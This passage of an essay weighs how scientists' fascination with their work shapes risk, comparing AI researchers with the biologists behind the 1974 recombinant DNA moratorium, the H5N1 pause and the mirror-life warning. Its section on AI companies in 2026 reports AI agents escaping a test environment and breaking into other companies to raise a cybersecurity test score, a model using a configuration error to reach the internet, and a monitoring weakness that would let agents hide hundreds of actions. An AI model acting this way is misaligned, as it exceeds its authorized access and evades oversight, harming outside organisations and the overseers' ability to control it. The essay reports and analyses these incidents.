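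Disbelief in the danger removes a reason to stop, though it is not itself a motive. It would explain why someone builds AI for money, pleasure or the public good without feeling torn. In Field's sample, 43 percent agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, and 42 percent agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. These groups are too large to ignore when explaining how the field behaves. But disbelief poorly explains the conduct of people who say the danger is real. By Coxon's account, quoted in International Business Times, it does not fit company executives either, because he hears the same people who sound sensible in the press "express fear privately".

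Some disbelief may come from not having looked into the subject. Much of the case for worrying about AI rests on instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources. Field found that 63 percent of his respondents had never heard of it or knew little more than its name. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than oneself, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41 percent of everyone else.

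Field suspects that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. But worried people also have more reason to read about safety, and the correlations are weak (−0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks). He also gave each respondent a randomly chosen one of four short passages to read, and the passages barely changed anyone's opinion. Five minutes of reading can't teach much, so this doesn't settle the matter. It is still odd for someone to spend a career on AI and never look up one of the main arguments that it could be dangerous. Curiosity might explain this if fascination with the technical side kept them from looking, but they might just be busy.

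Other sceptics know the arguments and reject them. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct three replies that often appear in the press. One is the distraction argument, that talk of extinction increases hype and lets technology executives dominate the debate, and so distracts from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such talk caused the boom in AI investment, and thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT caused both the boom and the worry. A researcher could accept the distraction argument and still put the risk of extinction at 10 percent, because the argument is a reason to talk less about extinction, not a reason to think it unlikely.

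### Is scale sweet?

Some people would object that Oppenheimer's phrase doesn't describe modern AI. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that over seventy years of AI research, researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge of chess, Go or speech into their programs, and had lost to general methods that used more computing power. The lesson is bitter because the researchers had been proud of their insights. If today's systems owe their abilities more to bigger data centres than to beautiful ideas, they aren't technically sweet, and it seems wrong to blame the people who build them for being seduced by elegance.

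The objection is fair to the phrase "technically sweet", but it weakens the charge of vicious curiosity much less. Making a thing work can absorb people who don't find it elegant. Hinton considered backpropagation intellectually unsatisfying and spent decades on it anyway. Scale also has its own attraction. When a simple method keeps improving as researchers add computers, each success leaves them wondering what would happen if they made it ten times larger, so the work is never quite finished in the way an elegant proof is.

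Scale makes it harder for a researcher to build a powerful system just because she is curious. A professor in the 1980s could try out an idea on the computer in his laboratory. The largest training runs now need so many chips that they require approval from executives and investors, who will want to hear about revenue or rivals. Much of the work, such as cleaning data and finding out why a machine crashed overnight, is also tedious. People who do this for years probably get something from it besides the pleasure of discovery, though some may put up with it to see the final result.

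Many researchers doubt that scale alone will produce artificial general intelligence. O'Donovan and colleagues mention a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would do so. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 52 percent thought that general intelligence required a fundamental breakthrough and 22 percent thought that it already existed. The two samples are too different to show a trend. If the doubters are right, the missing piece might be the kind of elegant idea that Oppenheimer called "technically sweet."

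### Bad motives and true conclusions

Even if we could show that a researcher thinks AI is safe only because she loves working on it, AI might still be safe. People often reach true conclusions for bad reasons, and exposing her motives does not reveal a mistake in her argument. The same goes for the people who warn about AI, some of whom enjoy the attention or need funding for safety research. If each side discussed only the other's motives, neither would learn whether AI is safe.

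The easier an argument is to check, the less its author's motives matter. Mathematicians can look for errors in a proof without knowing why its author wrote it. But when a researcher says that she has thought about the danger and puts it at 2 percent, her audience has little to check and must mostly decide how far to trust her. It then makes sense to ask whether she would have said the same if the danger were greater, which motivated reasoning would make more likely. This is a reason to rely less on her estimate, but it does not show that the true figure is higher.

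An invented example shows how much an expert's motives could matter. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new AI systems are dangerous, and a company asks an expert about each one. An expert with no stake in the answer flags 70 of the 100 dangerous systems and 90 of the 900 safe ones. When she calls a system safe, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10 percent to about 3.6 percent (30 systems out of 840). Her fascinated colleague hates to raise the alarm, so he flags only 30 of the dangerous systems and 18 of the safe ones. When he calls a system safe, the chance that it is dangerous is still about 7.4 percent (70 out of 952), so his reassurance is weak evidence of safety.

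His warnings are more reliable than hers. When he calls a system dangerous, he is right about 63 percent of the time (30 out of 48), compared with 44 percent for her (70 out of 160). By this reasoning, we should take people who love building AI more seriously when they say it could kill everyone than when they say it is fine.

Some critics would not give these warnings any extra weight. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. If alarming predictions make a company's products sound powerful, or the company sound responsible, its staff have a motive to warn as well as to reassure. Coxon anticipated this suspicion and wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". He is easier to believe on this than an executive would be, because he had just resigned.

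## How scientists have held back from research that attracted them

Scientists don't always go ahead with something technically sweet, though Oppenheimer spoke as if they did. Groups of biologists have agreed at least three times since 1974 to put off attractive experiments because they might be dangerous, and in 2026 AI companies interrupted some of their most important work.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

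In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to carry new genes into animal cells. In June 1971 his graduate student Janet Mertz described the plans at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there who later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", telephoned Berg to object. As Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Pollack was alarmed that the genes might end up in a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

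Berg consulted other colleagues, and several also feared that bacteria carrying the virus's DNA could escape and give people cancer. His team had already joined bacterial genes to the virus's DNA, but Berg recalled in *Nature* in 2008 that they put off further experiments until they could be sure there was no risk.

By 1974 several other groups were planning to join DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA). In July of that year, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link the DNA of animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were worried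 about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that, because of their request, some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Two of them, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had helped to make some of the first recombinant molecules.

Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed that the research should continue under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines the following year.

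These scientists held back from research they wanted to do. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, describes them as excited by the discoveries they might make and the prospect of drugs such as insulin, but terrified of accidentally creating a disease. Fredrickson describes a young, competitive field whose members worried more about staying ahead of one another than about germs. Any of them could have gained seven months on their rivals by ignoring the letter.

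*Asilomar '75* (2008), a blog post about Berg's essay, points out that most of the fears turned out to be unfounded. So we can't credit the moratorium with preventing a disaster, though the scientists weren't necessarily wrong to stop, because in 1974 they had almost no data on the hazards.

### Influenza and mirror life

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from one person to another. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo wanted to know which mutations would let it spread among mammals, so that health officials could watch for them. To find out, their laboratories made viruses that could spread this way, as *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains. In September 2011 Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his virus passed between ferrets, which influenza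 researchers use as a substitute for people. A US advisory board on biosecurity then recommended that journals publish the two laboratories' papers without detailed methods.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause, during which they would not make H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals or experiment with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they defended the research as safe and important but acknowledged the "intense public debate" about it. They extended the pause, and after about ten months three of the leading researchers called for work to resume, saying the conditions for this "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". The original 39 and one new signatory ended the pause in January 2013.

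The dispute went on for much longer. The US government paused funding for many experiments of this kind from October 2014 to December 2017. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that the World Health Organization had expected such studies to continue under appropriate conditions, because they could help reduce the danger from H5N1. A decade later, after COVID-19, *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* still examined whether such studies were needed.

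In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and Belkaid, with 35 co-authors, warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* against making mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things could in principle come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators recognize bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop it. Some of the authors had worked towards mirror life themselves. The group concluded that mirror organisms "should not be created", as quoted in *The story of mirror life* (2025).

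One author, the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, who studies the origin of life, thought mirror life was probably quite far off. Estimates ranged from 10 to 50 years. So the authors were renouncing a distant goal, which is easier than renouncing an experiment planned for next month. They will find restraint hardest if somebody gets close to making a mirror cell. The authors planned further meetings, in Manchester and Singapore among other places, where other scientists could scrutinize the warning.

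### AI companies in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organizations' systems during testing.

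A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison counts 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter said that the world might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026), but it did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Unlike the biologists of 1974, who promised to defer particular experiments, the signatories could continue to train larger models.

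OpenAI interrupted its own work. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra would be able to find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026) quotes Altman's hope that the delay before its release would be "not too long". On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it was tightening its safeguards because of the Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability. It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run of this kind. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training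 run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) says the extra security caused "significant costs and delays". The monitoring alone increased the computing needed for the monitored work by about 20 percent. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

In September another OpenAI model, still in research, used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause it had AI agents try to escape its research systems, and they found several previously unknown ways out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October without internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it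 had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks over the summer and halted outside cybersecurity tests.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because a more capable version of the agent swarm in the Hugging Face incident could have caused a catastrophe. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He specified that pacing does not mean halting training. In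 November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

### Building first, after all

The influenza pause fits Oppenheimer's order of events almost exactly. The researchers made the viruses, learned that they worked, and then argued about what to do with them. Leaving the new viruses alone for a year was a sacrifice, but the researchers already had the answer to their most interesting question.

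Most of the AI companies' restraint also came after they had built the system. Astra existed before OpenAI slowed down because of it, and GPT-6.1 Astra was ready to test before OpenAI decided against releasing it. When Amodei called for slower progress, Elon Musk replied that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold what they had built, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Oppenheimer had also expected the argument to be about what to do with a technology once it was built.

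OpenAI's large training run is a partial exception, because the company delayed it before anyone knew what the result would be. But the delay was short, and it came after the July break-ins. The pauses are also rather weak evidence about fascination, because a company can order its researchers to stop however much they want to continue.

In 1974, the biologists put off two especially worrying uses of their method for joining DNA, though nobody had shown that either was harmful. By then the method already worked, and they had used it to put toad genes into bacteria. Oppenheimer's remark describes how they developed the method, but not what they did next. The physicists who had tried to hold back in 1939 were much less strict. They asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany could use, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, but did not ask them to stop the research.

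Mirror life is the clearest counterexample to the claim that scientists always build first and consider the risks later. Nobody had made a mirror organism, and there had been no accident. Scientists concluded from what biologists already know about immune systems and ecology that such organisms could be dangerous, and some of them gave up a goal that had attracted them. One case doesn't show how often scientists do build first, though.

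Amodei argues for building first. He thinks slowing down in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models, by contrast, "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, people who stop too early have nothing useful to do with the time. The mirror-life scientists could stop early because they had a good theory of what might go wrong. AI researchers have no comparable theory, which could be a reason to build carefully to develop one, or a reason to be more afraid of building. Amodei's argument is also the one we would expect from someone who wanted to build anyway, though that doesn't make it wrong.

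These cases are well known, so they can't show how common restraint is. A scientist who drops a dangerous idea after talking with a colleague usually leaves no record of it. The same is usually true of one who should have dropped the idea but pursued it and, by luck, caused no harm.

### What helped people stop

Neil Manson's epistemic restraint and Aquinas's *studiositas* are virtues of individuals, but in these cases much depended on what the scientists had agreed with one another and on who was watching them.

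It helps scientists to decide before their work succeeds what would make them stop and what would let them start again, because after a success they have a result to protect. The 1974 letter named the experiments to defer and asked scientists to wait until the hazards had been better evaluated or someone had found a way to contain them. These conditions were vague, but they gave the Asilomar meeting a definite job. The influenza researchers set a 60-day limit on their pause, but only after they had made the viruses, and they later judged for themselves whether the conditions for resuming had been met.

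OpenAI had defined a "critical" level of hacking ability before Astra came close to it. This seems to have worked, because OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. But the rule led OpenAI to improve security rather than give up the model, and it began releasing Astra to selected customers less than a month later. Anthropic's pledge also set a condition in advance, but it failed because the company could withdraw it, and did so a few months before the incidents that might have tested it.

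Restraint is also more reliable if someone outside the project helps judge the danger. Pollack, who worked in another laboratory and had no experiment to lose, saw a problem with Berg's plans. Berg listened, but other scientists might not. At Asilomar, however, most of the people who wrote the rules would also have to follow them. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the meeting's legacy is this model of scientists governing themselves, more than any particular rule. Many people outside science did not accept the model at the time, and years of angry hearings and lawsuits followed.

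The AI companies have made some progress here. In October two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Anthropic also began working with evaluators inside the company. In December the blogger thezvi complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies were giving evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. And evaluators can find a fault without having the power to stop a training run, which is what it would take to stop Ines.

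Scientists who love a problem may find it easier to leave alone if they have another that interests them just as much. The biologists of 1974 had plenty to do besides the two types of experiment they deferred. The mirror-life warning was about whole organisms, so chemists were still free to study individual mirror-image molecules, some of which might be useful as drugs. In AI, the obvious alternative is to study existing models, and Amodei's talk of a gold mine seems meant to make this attractive. It would be useful to know whether people who love making models more capable would enjoy working out why those models misbehave. We can't tell from these cases whether having another problem to work on helped the scientists hold back, because nobody seems to have asked them what they would have done without one.

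### Trusting others to stop

Scientists find it hard to give up a discovery if somebody else will soon make it. Molecular biology in 1974 was a small field in which most of the leading researchers knew one another and relied on public money. The main influenza laboratories all signed the same statement. AI companies are richer, more secretive and in open competition. Axios compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

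An invented example shows what outside evaluators could change. Suppose two companies each value a month at 3 if both go slowly and at 1 if both race. If only one races, the month is worth 4 to that company and 0 to the other. In any single month, each company does better by racing (4 instead of 3 if the other goes slowly, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races). So both race, and each gets 1.

Now suppose they agree to go slowly for a year, and each will start racing as soon as it catches the other cheating. Keeping the agreement is worth 36 to each company (12 × 3). A company that cheats from the start and hides it for *m* months gets

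4*m* + (12 − *m*)

which is more than 36 only if *m* is greater than 8. If evaluators would expose the cheating after one month, it is worth only 15, and an honest year is a much better choice. Cheating in the final month would still pay, so the agreement should not have an end date that both sides know. Amodei calls evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and on these figures he is right, provided they can see enough and are free to report it.

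Two honest companies would not be enough, however, because one team that disagrees about the danger can undo the restraint of all the others, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's call, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. That suspicion had some basis, since Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The American and Chinese governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but doesn't limit what either side builds.

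### The case against holding back

People can die if restraint delays something useful. Before the famous Asilomar meeting, Berg helped organize another on the hazards of virus research, where Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would leave less money for research and slow it down. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes him as saying that people who believed in their mission of controlling cancer ought "to accept some risk". Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

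The strength of this objection depends mostly on the length of the delay. The 1974 moratorium lasted seven months, and by 1982 companies were selling insulin made by engineered bacteria. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. Either delay would be worth accepting for even a modest reduction in the risk of catastrophe. The mirror-life paper goes much further, calling on people to give up the goal altogether, along with any medical use that only a whole mirror organism could have. Black was also talking about risks to people in general, who had not agreed to take them for the sake of his mission.

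Stopping may also prevent scientists from learning how dangerous the work is. At Asilomar, the French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, whom Fredrickson quotes, asked how anyone could find out without experimenting, and so without taking at least a small risk. The 1974 letter already contained a partial answer, a proposed programme of experiments to evaluate the hazards while the riskiest work waited. This is possible when a safer experiment can stand in for a dangerous one. It is less clear that researchers can learn from small AI models what much larger ones will do.

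Scientists who restrain themselves may also lose some of their freedom. Fredrickson thought the molecular biologists had put theirs at risk, because their moratorium drew legislators' attention and attempts to ban the research altogether followed. Losing that freedom would matter to scientists, but it is a weak reason to keep quiet about a danger, since people whom an experiment could harm may reasonably want a say in it.

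AI companies rely most on the objection that if careful people stop, careless people will do the work. Amodei argues that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian governments, and that a responsible company at the front of the field can pull the others towards better practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds everyone up. The argument is sound only if the company really is more careful than the others, and if its good example reduces the danger more than its progress increases it. Researchers who are fascinated by the work have a reason to believe both, because then they can justify continuing.

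The argument is just an excuse unless some evidence would make the careful company stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. The blogger thezvi replies that Amodei has not explained why he thinks the company would notice if it could not.
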